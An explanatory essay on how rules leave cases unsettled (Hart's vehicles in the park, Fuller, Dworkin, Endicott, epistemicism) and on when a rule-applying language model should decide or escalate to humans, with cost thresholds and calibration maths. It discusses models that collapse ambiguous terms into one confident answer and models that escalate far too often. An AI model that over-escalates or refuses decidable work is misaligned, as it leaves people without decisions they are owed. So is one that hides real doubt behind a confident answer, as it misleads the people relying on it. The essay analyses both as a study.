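# Detecting When a Rule Does Not Settle a Case, and Escalating Such Cases to Humans

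## What it means for a rule not to settle a case

"No vehicles in the park" is the standard example in legal philosophy of a rule that settles some cases and leaves others open. H. L. A. Hart (1958) used it in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* to show how general words apply to particular facts. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have begun to apply written rules. They label posts under a platform's speech policy, screen library books against a statute, and check other models' answers against a developer's principles. In some cases, the words of the rule give no agreed answer. Whether a model can notice such a case, and what it should do then, depends first on the kind of doubt the case raises.

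Suppose a park warden, human or machine, receives three reports. In the first, someone drove a car through the gate. A car is a vehicle on any reading, and the warden can act. In the second, someone rode in on a bicycle. The warden knows all there is to know about the event and still has a question to answer, because people who agree on every fact may differ over whether a bicycle counts. In the third, a visitor says that "something with wheels" went in. That could be a car, a pram or a suitcase. Here the trouble lies in the report, and a second witness might clear it up. (Or might not: if the thing turns out to be a bicycle, the warden has swapped one doubt for another.)

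Doubt can also come from the warden. Suppose the town's court ruled years ago that bicycles are vehicles under this ordinance. The bicycle is then a settled case, and a warden who has never read the ruling hesitates out of ignorance. When the warden is a language model, this doubt is called model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty, and more knowledge or skill would remove it.

Ignorance and real unclarity are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the example "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" One can find the answer by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. A person who declares such a question indeterminate stops looking too early. The opposite mistake is to keep looking for a fact about bicycles that does not exist. Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished ignorance from vagueness in a 1902 dictionary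 entry, which the encyclopedia quotes. He held that a vague statement is uncertain not because of the interpreter's ignorance but "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". Similarly, a case is indeterminate when the rule, properly understood and with all the facts known, does not fix one correct answer.

### How words leave a case open

A term is vague when it has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. "Tall" describes height, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. A term is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings. "Child" can mean a person's offspring of any age, or a young person. If a sign at a park gate reads "Members' children enter free", a member's forty-year-old son gets in free under the first meaning but has to pay under the second.

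Many words are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", a common word in rules for AI. It may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who settles on emotional harm still has to decide how much distress counts.

Ambiguity and vagueness have different remedies, which will matter when a model has to choose what to do. Whoever wrote an ambiguous sign can resolve it by saying which meaning was intended, without changing the rule. A vague sign can't be resolved this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Setting the cutoff at eighteen therefore adds something to the rule.

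Open texture means that any general term may meet cases that its past use does not settle. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the phrase, and Hart brought it into legal theory. A vehicle ordinance from the 1950s may have worked without trouble for decades until somebody flew a delivery drone along the footpath at knee height. Nobody had developed a test for whether a small flying machine was a vehicle, because nobody had needed one. A drafter can reduce vagueness by adding definitions, but cannot list every future invention.

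Hart called the two resulting regions the core and the penumbra. The core of a rule holds the standard instances, such as the car, about which nobody feels doubt. The penumbra holds the debatable ones, such as roller skates, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Hart argued that logic alone cannot settle a case in the penumbra, so whoever classifies it makes a decision that the words do not dictate. Critics of this view include Lon Fuller, who held that a rule's language by itself never determines any outcome, as *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts.

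The borders of both regions can shift as courts decide cases. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, describes how decided cases accumulate around a phrase until later ones can be placed by comparison with them. The imagined ruling on bicycles took bicycles out of the penumbra in this way. A rule's purpose can also shift the borders. In *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people twelve rules each, such as a ban on electronic devices in a theatre. For each rule, participants picked which of twelve pictured objects would break it (or, for some rules, satisfy it). Sometimes they saw only the rule, and sometimes they also read why the authority had made it. Participants picked a flashlight, a doubtful example of an electronic device, most often when the managers' stated worry was distracting light. Almost nobody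 picked a candle under any condition, though it also gives light, and a candle is not an electronic device.

The rule's purpose mainly affected judgments about the doubtful objects, though it also affected some clear members of the category. People chose a boombox more often when the stated concern was noise, or when they read no reason at all, than when they read the other stated aims. Judgments about most objects, about 72 per cent, hardly changed. A case can seem unsettled on the text alone but settled once the reader knows the rule's purpose, so a model that applies a rule from its text alone may report a doubt that one sentence of background would remove.

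### Measuring a split

When several readers judge the same case, their answers may divide, and entropy measures how evenly. For a yes-or-no question in which a share *p* of the readers answer yes, the formula is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

If ten readers all call a car a vehicle, the entropy of their answers is 0. If nine say another object is a vehicle and one says it isn't, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If they split five to five, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers. The readers may be people or several language models.

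Entropy distinguishes a close case from a clear one, which a single answer cannot do. McAdams and Engel (2024), in *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning*, imagine a model with a 51 per cent probability of including bicycles in "vehicle" and a 49 per cent probability of excluding them. If the model reports only its most probable answer, its output is "yes" for a bicycle, just as it would be for a car. The entropy, however, is above 0.999 for the bicycle and close to zero for the car. For this reason they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two OpenAI models then available to them, and asked it each question 100 times. They feared that the more accurate GPT-4 would suppress plausible minority readings.

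However, entropy does not show why readers disagree. Ten wardens who are told only about "something with wheels" may also split five to five, because some guess that it is a car and others that it is a pram. The entropy is then 1 bit, even though the wardens agree on what "vehicle" means.

### Four responses

A system that applies a rule to a case can decide the case, ask a question and decide later, abstain, or escalate. Abstaining means withholding a decision, whether or not someone else then makes it. Escalating means passing the case to a human or a higher authority instead of deciding it. Which of these helps depends on where the doubt comes from.

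| Source of doubt | Example | What would remove it | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A car in the park | Nothing needed | Decide |
| Vague term | A bicycle | Someone with authority draws the line | Escalate |
| Ambiguous term | A member's adult son at the gate | The author says which meaning was intended | Ask the author, or escalate |
| Missing facts | "Something with wheels" | A fuller report | Ask the witness; abstain if nobody knows |
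| Model uncertainty | A court ruling the model has not read | The ruling, or a more capable model | Look it up and decide; otherwise escalate |

When both the facts and the rule's application are in doubt, it makes sense to ask about the facts first, because the thing with wheels may turn out to be a car, and then there is nothing to escalate. If a warden sends the vague report straight to the town hall, the staff there will lack the same evidence the warden did.

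Escalating a vague case works because the official who receives it has the standing to decide it. In the bicycle case, the official has no hidden answer either, and may read English no better than the model does. But Hart wrote that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the words cover the case, and an official can give reasons, sign them and face an appeal. Passing a case to just any human is therefore not enough. An underpaid reviewer with ten seconds per case and no power to set policy will supply an answer, but not the accountable decision the case needs.

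Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model meets a term with several legitimate readings and returns one as though it were the only one. (They use "ambiguity" broadly, to cover vagueness as well.) They acknowledge that people do this constantly, but think the machine version differs because one model's habits affect a great many cases, users tend to take its fluent output as final, and its choice is not backed by a recognised procedure. They do not conclude that models should never choose. A parent who asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child probably wants an answer and can easily overrule it. Deciding an open case is a fault only when the choice does harm that another response would have avoided, and much of the difficulty is in telling when that is so.

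Unlike the other responses, abstention removes no doubt of any kind. It avoids a wrong decision while the doubt lasts, but it has effects of its own. For example, while the warden withholds judgment, the bicycle stays in the park.

### Where language models apply written rules

Platforms now routinely have language models label posts under terms such as "hate speech" and "incitement", according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues. These terms are harder to apply than "vehicle", which is already hard. David Turner built an online game, No Vehicles in the Park, to make this point about content moderation. Players get a rule, some instructions for reading it and a short series of cases. Luu reports in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* that players disagree about how the rule applies.

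Governments are also piloting language-model tools that parse regulations and give people guidance on their own situation. In 2023 a school district in Iowa, which had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", put its whole catalogue through ChatGPT instead of having staff review each book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to the Bible as the obvious borderline case. If the model answers only yes or no, nobody who uses the answer learns that the case was borderline. A benefits office that used such a tool would face the same problem with a word like "household" if, say, a claimant's brother slept on the sofa four nights a week. An older and simpler system, the automated tax assistant of the US Internal Revenue Service, shows how this could harm the claimant. It works through fixed questions, including whether an expense was "necessary", and a taxpayer may rely on its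 answer and find out later that the courts disagree.

AI developers also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a written "constitution" of general principles. Caputo observes that the model has to interpret such principles, and does so using what its training has taught it about the words. Some rules are worded very broadly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined 56 rules, one of which requires a model to "minimize existential risks for humanity". The five models used as judges in that work did not always agree on whether a response complied with a rule. When a moderator rules on a borderline post, its author may complain, but when a model applies a principle to its own draft answer, usually no one sees the borderline case.

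### The measurement problem

Testing whether a model notices unclear cases requires a list of cases that truly are unclear, and nobody has an undisputed one. Researchers usually score a model by comparing its answers with a "gold label", a single rating per item distilled from several human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that this method fails when an item has more than one correct rating, as the items at issue here do. Counting votes instead of merging them is better, but raters may disagree because facts are missing or answers were careless as easily as because the rule leaves the case open. Kruse (2025), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, takes as "ground truth" a 2020 study by Kevin Tobia in which people said whether each of 25 objects is a vehicle. That is a reasonable benchmark for ordinary usage, which was Kruse's subject, but it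 doesn't establish whether a park rule with a known purpose covers the object. It also fits the philosophers' examples rather loosely. In Kruse's chart the bicycle, Hart's debatable case, comes just below the airplane and above the canoe and the skateboard.

Someone then has to choose where "unclear" begins. Waldon and colleagues counted an object as an edge case if its average rating for membership in the category fell between 0.25 and 0.75 on a 0-to-1 scale, which made 17 per cent of their objects edge cases. Limits of 0.2 and 0.8 would have been just as defensible and could have produced a longer list. Better data would not obviously help, because "borderline" may itself be a vague word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that twilight lies on the border between day and night, but people are no surer of when twilight starts than of when night does. Some philosophers think this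 regress is an illusion. While that dispute remains unsettled, either the model or the list may be wrong when a model disagrees with a researcher's list of unclear cases.

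## Legal theorists on whether rules leave cases undecided

Legal theorists disagree about whether the law leaves any cases undecided. Some hold that almost every legal question has one right answer, even when nobody can prove what it is. A few have written as though no legal question has a single right answer. A model that flags a case as unsettled would be right under some of these views and wrong under others, so anyone who designs a test for such models takes a side in this disagreement, whether or not they realize it.

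An example makes the differences easier to see. A woman drives a motorised wheelchair into a park where a sign reads "No vehicles". The warden knows all the facts about the chair and why she uses it, and no court has ruled on wheelchairs.

### Gaps that nobody has thought of

Waismann developed open texture in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*, to attack the doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is the method of checking it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his deliberately strange examples. Someone reports a cat next door, and the animal looks like a cat and purrs when stroked. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Neither the way English speakers have used the word "cat" so far nor a closer look at the animal would determine whether it is still a cat.

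Waismann thought that even a word as exact as "gold" is open in this way, because nobody who defines it can know what to guard against. Replacing a vague word such as "large" with a number does not remove the difficulty. An Ontario regulation forbade people to take a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) asks about a frog whose curved tibia measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape.

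Not everyone accepts Waismann's account. Many later philosophers hold that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the known samples, in which case chemists could discover whether a strange new metal is gold. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects more broadly that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Waismann's account is easier to defend for "vehicle", because the word names a kind of artefact and no laboratory result will show whether a wheelchair is one.

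### A choice in the penumbra

Hart wrote of the open texture of law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), but Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that he used the phrase differently from Waismann before him. Waismann, whose original German term was *Porosität der Begriffe* ("porosity of concepts"), had in mind doubts that might one day arise about any empirical word. Hart was concerned with particular situations that the general wording of a rule fails to capture, which is closer to what lawyers usually call vagueness.

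In chapter 7 of the book, Hart gave two reasons why such situations keep arising. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have therefore not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles to preserve peace and quiet is thinking of cars, and has not considered whether it would give up a little quiet so that a child can drive an electric toy car. When a child wants to do so, somebody has to weigh the quiet against the child's use of the car. Hart called this discretion, and held that whoever exercises it makes the council's aim more definite.

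If the wheelchair belongs in the penumbra, the warden has a choice to make, and the worst mistake would be not to notice it. Hart's 1958 article describes a judge who makes this mistake. The judge observes that a standard vehicle normally travels on land, can carry a person, and can propel itself, and he uses these three features as the test of a vehicle in every context. A motorised wheelchair passes the test and a bicycle doesn't, so the woman has to leave and the cyclist may stay. Hart thought one might as well toss a penny. The judge reasons logically, but he does not see, or pretends not to see, that the word "vehicle" is open to other readings.

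Hart did not extend this discretion to every case, writing that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines." An ambulance is harder for him to explain than the wheelchair. Everyone calls it a vehicle, which seems to put it in the core, yet few people would think the sign bars it from reaching a man who has collapsed by the pond. Hart later granted that a legal system often has resources besides the words of its rules. Endicott suggests reading this as an admission that *The Concept of Law* had not explained the ambulance. He adds that ordinary speech has such resources too, since a police officer can sensibly say "keep all vehicles away so that the ambulances can get through."

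### Purpose and the war memorial

Lon Fuller had already challenged the same part of Hart's account in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, and other residents who considered it an eyesore appealed to the sign banning vehicles. On the road, anyone would call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller thought that one could not tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. As Schauer points out, Fuller's disagreement was with Hart's account of the core, and he would have had little objection to the account of the penumbra.

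Fuller also explained why some cases look easy. He argued that the rule plainly keeps out a noisy car because it would do so whether the town wanted quiet or wanted to protect people out for a stroll. Readers see this "without thinking" and attribute it to the meaning of the word "vehicle". His explanation implies that a case is clear when every plausible statement of the rule's purpose gives the same answer. The wheelchair is close to a clear case because it makes little noise and moves at walking pace, so the warden can let it in under either purpose. The memorial is harder because it is compatible with keeping the paths safe but not with keeping the lawn uncluttered.

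Fuller's other example is a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning and was sitting upright, snoring gently. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the other man has betrayed the law, and he plainly expects the answer no. A model that checked only whether each man was asleep would treat both cases as clear and, if Fuller is right, decide both wrongly.

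Hart replied that if aims and policies count as part of every rule, then every case is open to reconsideration, including that of the family car, and rules no longer control anyone's decisions. Fuller's test also has a practical weakness, because people may disagree about which purposes are plausible. The survey by Waldon and colleagues gives Hart some support, since a rule's purpose mattered mainly for the doubtful objects.

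### Dworkin's argument for right answers

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) argued that nearly every case in a developed legal system has a right answer. His example is a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. Tom sues to enforce it, and Tim argues that it is void. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Very few of the legislators had thought about the question when they voted, and they are now evenly split on it.

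Dworkin starts by observing that lawyers treat a contract as either valid or not valid, and a defendant as either liable or not liable. If one of the two must be true, the question has an answer, even when people are unsure which it is. People are unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but they do not conclude that the question has no answer. Someone who thinks Tom's case has no answer must therefore show why the contract need not be either valid or not valid.

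One argument that rules leave some cases undecided is that a third category lies between "valid" and "not valid", as middle age lies between youth and old age. A legal system could have such a category. For example, it might call a contract "inchoate" if the younger party is between sixteen and twenty, and let the judge choose whether to enforce it. But real lawyers have no such term and use "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid". Saying that the law may be silent does not help either, because, as Dworkin replied, this treats the law as a person who might speak or keep quiet.

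A more serious proposal is that there is no third category but that in some cases neither "valid" nor "not valid" is true. Dworkin examined three arguments for this.

- **Vagueness.** "Sacrilegious" is a vague word, so the law that contains it must be unsettled too. Dworkin answered that the words of a statute do not fix its legal effect alone, because lawyers also use principles of interpretation. They could adopt the principle that a vague statute changes the law only as far as its undisputed core reaches. Tom's contract would then be valid, and the wheelchair could enter the park, although both words would be as vague as before. Dworkin did not recommend this principle. He used it to show that a vague word need not produce an unsettled law.
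- **Positivism.** On this theory law exists only through human acts such as commands and enactments, and perhaps nobody has enacted either answer. Dworkin imagined scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real boy. If they may assert only what Dickens wrote or implied, many questions about David have no answer. If they may also assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote, few questions of any interest stay open. (David's blood group might.) Dworkin thought legal argument resembled the second version of the game.
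- **Controversy.** If reasonable lawyers who know all the facts still cannot prove an answer, there is none to prove. Dworkin considered this the most influential of the arguments. It assumes, he replied, that only physical facts and facts about people's behaviour and attitudes could make a legal claim true. The Copperfield scholars have reasons for their opinions and can tell strong arguments from weak ones, even when they cannot compel each other to agree.

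For Dworkin, the right answer is the one that follows from the best justification of the settled law. A lawyer compares possible justifications first by how much of the settled law each would reproduce, and then by how good each is as political morality. A case lacks a right answer only if the competing justifications tie on both counts. Dworkin expected such cases to be extremely rare in Britain and the United States, if they occurred at all, and held that anyone who claims to have found one must argue for it.

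This method considers much more than the sign when deciding whether the wheelchair is allowed. If the town has put ramps on its public buildings and must obey a statute against disability discrimination, a reading that excluded the woman would fit badly with the rest of its law. She would then have a right to enter, even before any official considered her case.

Dworkin acknowledged two weaknesses in his argument. The first is that a moral sceptic will give no weight to the comparison of political moralities. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, defends the thesis by treating legal arguments as evaluative and holding that most evaluative questions have right answers, which will not persuade someone who doubts that they do. The second weakness is that the method needs plenty of settled law. Dworkin allowed that rival justifications may well fit equally closely where there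 are few settled rules, or where the rules govern only a limited range of conduct. A platform's speech policy, or a short list of principles for an AI model, seems much closer to that description than English law does, so even a convinced follower of Dworkin could expect real ties there.

### A million raves

Endicott replied to Dworkin with a thought experiment. A British statute lets the police order the organisers of a "rave" to turn off their music, and whether a concert counts as a rave depends on whether the noise is likely to cause serious distress. Imagine a million organisers in court together, ranging from one whose music distressed the whole of Shropshire to one who played "Greensleeves" on a Walkman, with each playing imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. Their judge is Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary judge of superhuman ability, who must convict or acquit each of them.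 At some point in the line, he will convict one organiser and acquit the next for materially the same conduct. No principle of liberty or public order justifies the difference, yet Dworkin's method was meant to secure consistency in principle.

Dworkin could answer that the law has resources beyond the words "serious distress". Endicott responds that those resources are usually vague too. For instance, judges might read criminal statutes narrowly and convict only when the noise is clearly likely to cause serious distress, but in some cases it will be doubtful whether "clearly" applies.

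Endicott also thinks that Dworkin defeated a badly worded version of the claim. In that version, "this contract is sacrilegious" is neither true nor false in a borderline case, so Dworkin can close the gap by telling judges to treat whatever is not true as false. Endicott would say only that it is unclear whether the contract is sacrilegious. Similarly, at sunset it may be unclear whether a given moment belongs to dusk or to darkness, without there being a third state between them. Dworkin's instruction would settle the case only if there were such a state.

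Endicott's argument shows that some of the million prosecutions have no right answer, unless there are sharp boundaries that nobody can detect. As Endicott notes, it does not show this of any particular prosecution, so someone compiling a list of unclear cases cannot use it to choose them. One could build a similar series for the park, running by tiny changes from a car through a golf buggy to a chair pushed by hand. The series would contain undecided cases, but whether the woman's wheelchair is among them would remain a matter of judgment.

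### Sharp lines that nobody can find

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen are the best known, accept the sharp boundaries. They hold that one organiser in the line was the last to hold a rave, though nobody knows or could find out which one. Most people find this view incredible at first, but a strong argument from logic supports it. Endicott sets out a version adapted from Williamson. Let *p* stand for "the wheelchair is a vehicle" and T(*p*) for "*p* is true".

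1. Suppose that neither *p* nor its denial is true: ¬(T(*p*) ∨ T(¬*p*)).
2. A statement is true exactly when what it states is so: T(*p*) ↔ *p*, and likewise for ¬*p*.
3. Substituting the second line into the first gives ¬(*p* ∨ ¬*p*).
4. This is equivalent to ¬*p* ∧ ¬¬*p*, or in words, the wheelchair is not a vehicle and it is not the case that it is not a vehicle.

The last line is a contradiction, so anyone who keeps the first line must give up either the second or some part of ordinary logic. If one keeps the second line and all of ordinary logic, the wheelchair either is a vehicle or is not. Endicott avoids the problem because he never asserts the first line.

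Williamson explains our ignorance of where a word's boundary lies by how knowledge works close to a boundary. The meaning of "vehicle" depends on how many people use the word. If they had used it slightly differently, the line would have fallen somewhere else and no one would have noticed. A person who placed the line correctly would therefore have guessed luckily, without knowing where it was. Critics find it hard to believe that loose everyday usage could fix such an exact line. Endicott prefers to think of a vague word as applying to things sufficiently similar to standard examples, where deciding what counts as "sufficiently" similar requires evaluation rather than measurement.

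Epistemicism complicates the contrast between unclear rules and ignorant readers, because epistemicists believe that some ignorance cannot be removed. Sorensen separates relative borderline cases, which a better-equipped inquirer could resolve, from absolute ones, which no inquirer could. If the wheelchair is an absolute borderline case, then neither the warden, a more capable model nor a supreme court could find the answer. Careful readers would hesitate or disagree about such a case, and further research would not help them. The same would be true of a case with no answer, so it is hard to see what experiment on a model could tell the two apart.

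### Doubt everywhere

Some American lawyers thought the law leaves far more cases undecided than Hart or Endicott did. Karl Llewellyn, one of the legal realists of the 1930s, wrote that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. He thought rules help people predict what officials will do and are otherwise "pretty playthings". Later in the century, members of the critical legal studies movement argued that every legal rule has a counter-rule, so a skilled lawyer can reason to either result. On this view, a lawyer could argue either way about whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park bans a wheelchair, and could also argue that it allows the family car.

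If that were literally true, detecting unclear cases would be trivial, since a model that flagged everything would never be wrong. Few people have held to it. Hart records in a footnote that Llewellyn later called his own phrases "unhappy words". Endicott surveyed writers who seem to claim that no question about how words apply has a single right answer, and concluded that none of them really holds this view, because each also concedes that there are plain cases.

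Lawrence Solum gave the critics a more exact answer in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987). He asked which of the imaginable outcomes of a case a judge could square with the legal materials. The law determines the case if only one outcome qualifies, and it is indeterminate if all of them do. If only some qualify, Solum called the law underdeterminate, and he held that it is often underdeterminate but seldom indeterminate. (Some writers use "indeterminate" more loosely, to cover both categories.) The warden might reasonably admit the wheelchair, turn it away, or admit it on the main path only, but nothing in the sign would support confiscating it. This suggests that a model could identify the outcomes a rule excludes and escalate only the choice among the rest, instead of just marking the case as unclear.

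### What would count as noticing

The theories disagree about what a model has noticed when it correctly flags a case, and about which flags are mistakes.

| View | What a correct flag reports | A mistaken report |
|---|---|---|
| Core and penumbra | The words allow more than one reading, and someone must choose | A flag on a family car |
| Purpose | Plausible purposes of the rule give different answers | A flag on the wheelchair just because "vehicle" is a doubtful name for it |
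| Right answers | Competent readers disagree, or the model is unsure | "No right answer", in an ordinary hard case |
| Vagueness | A competent, informed speaker would hesitate | An exact point at which the unclear cases begin |
| Epistemicism | Nobody can know the answer | "There is no answer" |
| Radical indeterminacy | Nothing of interest, since every case qualifies | "This case is clear" |
| Underdeterminacy | Several outcomes remain open and others do not | "Anything goes" |

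Nearly all of these theorists could accept a model's report that "competent readers would disagree about this" for the same case, but Dworkin and the epistemicists would reject a report that "the rule gives no answer here." The first, more modest report is also easier to check, because it concerns what people would do. Hart and Fuller would still list different cases as unclear, and the memorial truck would probably appear only on Fuller's list.

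A person who believes in right answers may still want the warden to escalate, for reasons of authority and legitimacy that apply even when the warden's answer is correct. Dworkin's method requires a judgment about which account of the town's law is best as political morality, and residents may want that judgment to come from someone they can vote out, or whose decision they can appeal. Even a warden who reasoned perfectly could not prove the result to the losing side, since Dworkin denies that a right answer has to be provable. The warden's reading also would not bind anyone else, so a colleague at the other gate might turn the same woman away tomorrow, whereas a court's ruling would cover both gates.

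Equally, someone who agrees with Hart that the wheelchair case calls for a choice may be content to leave that choice to the warden. Legislatures deliberately delegate such choices. Dworkin gives the example of a statute that sets a sentence of three to five years. The judge has no duty to pick one term within that range over another, and nobody expects the judge to refer the matter to a higher authority. Endicott regards settling disputes that the law leaves open as an important duty of judges in its own right. Whether a model should settle them too depends on whether someone with the authority to give it that job has done so.

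## The mathematics of deciding when to escalate

Suppose the town has told its warden, a language model, to decide the cases it can and send the rest to the town hall. The usual way to choose which cases to send is to compare the downsides of deciding a case with the downsides of sending it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets out this comparison for a model that either acts on its own answer or hands the case to a human.

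### The cost threshold

Let c_l be the cost of a review, which is mostly the reviewer's time, and let c_w be the cost of an error. A correct decision costs nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, then deciding the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_w. Escalating it costs c_l, assuming that the reviewer gets it right. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − *p*) × c_w, or equivalently, *p* < 1 − c_l / c_w.

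If a review costs 1 and an error costs 4, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. If an error costs no more than a review, there is no reason to escalate.

Suppose that 1,000 cases arrive. The model is 95 per cent accurate on the 900 easy cases and 60 per cent accurate on the 100 hard ones. If it decides them all, it makes 45 errors on the easy cases and 40 on the hard ones.

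| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide all 1,000 | 340 | 0 | 340 |
| Escalate the 100 hard cases | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| Escalate all 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Compared with having the system decide every case, escalating only the hard cases lowers the total cost by 60, while escalating every case nearly triples it. With these costs, a system that escalates far too often is much worse than one that never escalates.

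Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, notes that each answer needs its own threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that, on a single scale of harm, a human review counts as 1, wrongly removing a post as 4, and wrongly leaving up a threat as 20. A moderation model should then remove a post only if the probability that it breaks the rule against threats is above 75 per cent, leave it up only if that probability is below 5 per cent, and escalate it otherwise.

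### When the confidence estimate is wrong

The model has to estimate *p*. Suppose its estimates are all too high by the same amount, μ. If it escalates when its estimate is below 75 per cent, it is applying a threshold of 75 per cent minus μ to the true *p*, so it decides some cases that it should have escalated. If μ is negative, it escalates cases that it should have decided. Each misrouted case increases the expected loss by c_w times the distance between its true *p* and the correct threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

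In the example, a model that is overconfident by 20 points estimates an 80 per cent chance of being right on the hard cases, so it decides them all and the total cost rises from 280 to 340. A model that is underconfident by 25 points estimates a 70 per cent chance on the easy cases, so it escalates everything and the total rises to 1,000. A bias of 10 points in either direction would not change the total, because it would not move any case across the threshold. If the cases were instead spread evenly over all values of *p*, a bias of μ would add c_w × μ² / 2 to the cost per case, so doubling the bias would quadruple the extra cost.

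Removing the bias is not enough for a model to escalate well. It also has to give lower confidence to the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a model reports 91.5 per cent confidence for every case and is right in 915 of the 1,000. It is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But it cannot tell the hard cases from the easy ones, so it escalates none of them and its total loss is 340.

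In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves a bound that covers both problems. When the threshold is set correctly, the extra cost per case is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. For the model that always reports 91.5 per cent, the bound allows an excess cost of up to 252 over the 1,000 cases, and the actual excess is 60. The most harmful errors occur when the model is confident and wrong. Shaikh simulated these by giving some failing cases the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from zero to 30 per cent, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The escalation rate also fell, from 47 to 37 per cent, although the system needed more help.

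### Selective prediction

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer dates to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, according to *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), which applies the idea to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In 1970 Chow gave the best strategy for a classifier that receives a fixed penalty for each refusal, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). For a yes-or-no question, where the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a refusal, Chow's rule is to answer yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, no if it is below *c*, and otherwise refuse. This is the threshold derived above, with *c* equal to c_l / c_w.

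The rule does not require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *c* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability of yes is 88 or 96 per cent, since both are above 80. However, Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimated probabilities were badly wrong.

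Selective prediction systems answer some cases and decline others. Their two main measures are coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, and the error rate among those cases. In the worked example, the error rate is 8.5 per cent at full coverage and 5 per cent at 90 per cent coverage. Reducing coverage further would not lower the error rate, because the model cannot tell the remaining cases apart. An organisation that cannot quantify the harm from errors can use these measures to choose a threshold, for instance by setting a maximum error rate and letting the system decide as many cases as that limit allows.

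It matters which error rate the organisation limits. Some methods limit the share of all cases that the system both answers and gets wrong. A system that answered 10 cases out of 1,000 and got every one wrong would have an error rate of only 1 per cent by that measure. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among answered cases is more useful, since anyone can see which cases the system answered.

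### Learning to defer

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh's model drops this assumption, although its reviewer is a stronger AI model, not a person. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, escalating costs c_l + (1 − *q*) × c_w, and the threshold for a finished answer becomes *q* − c_l / c_w. If the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 75 to 65 per cent. Escalating the hard cases is still worthwhile, but the total rises from 280 to 320. If the reviewer is right only 80 per cent of the time, the threshold is 55 per cent, and the AI should handle even the hard cases itself.

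A reviewer's accuracy also varies from case to case. In learning to defer, a system uses records of an expert's past decisions to learn which cases that expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if only accuracy matters, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The system should therefore keep a low-confidence case if the expert is even less likely to get it right. If deferring carries a fixed penalty, whether or not the expert is right, the method reduces to Chow's rule.

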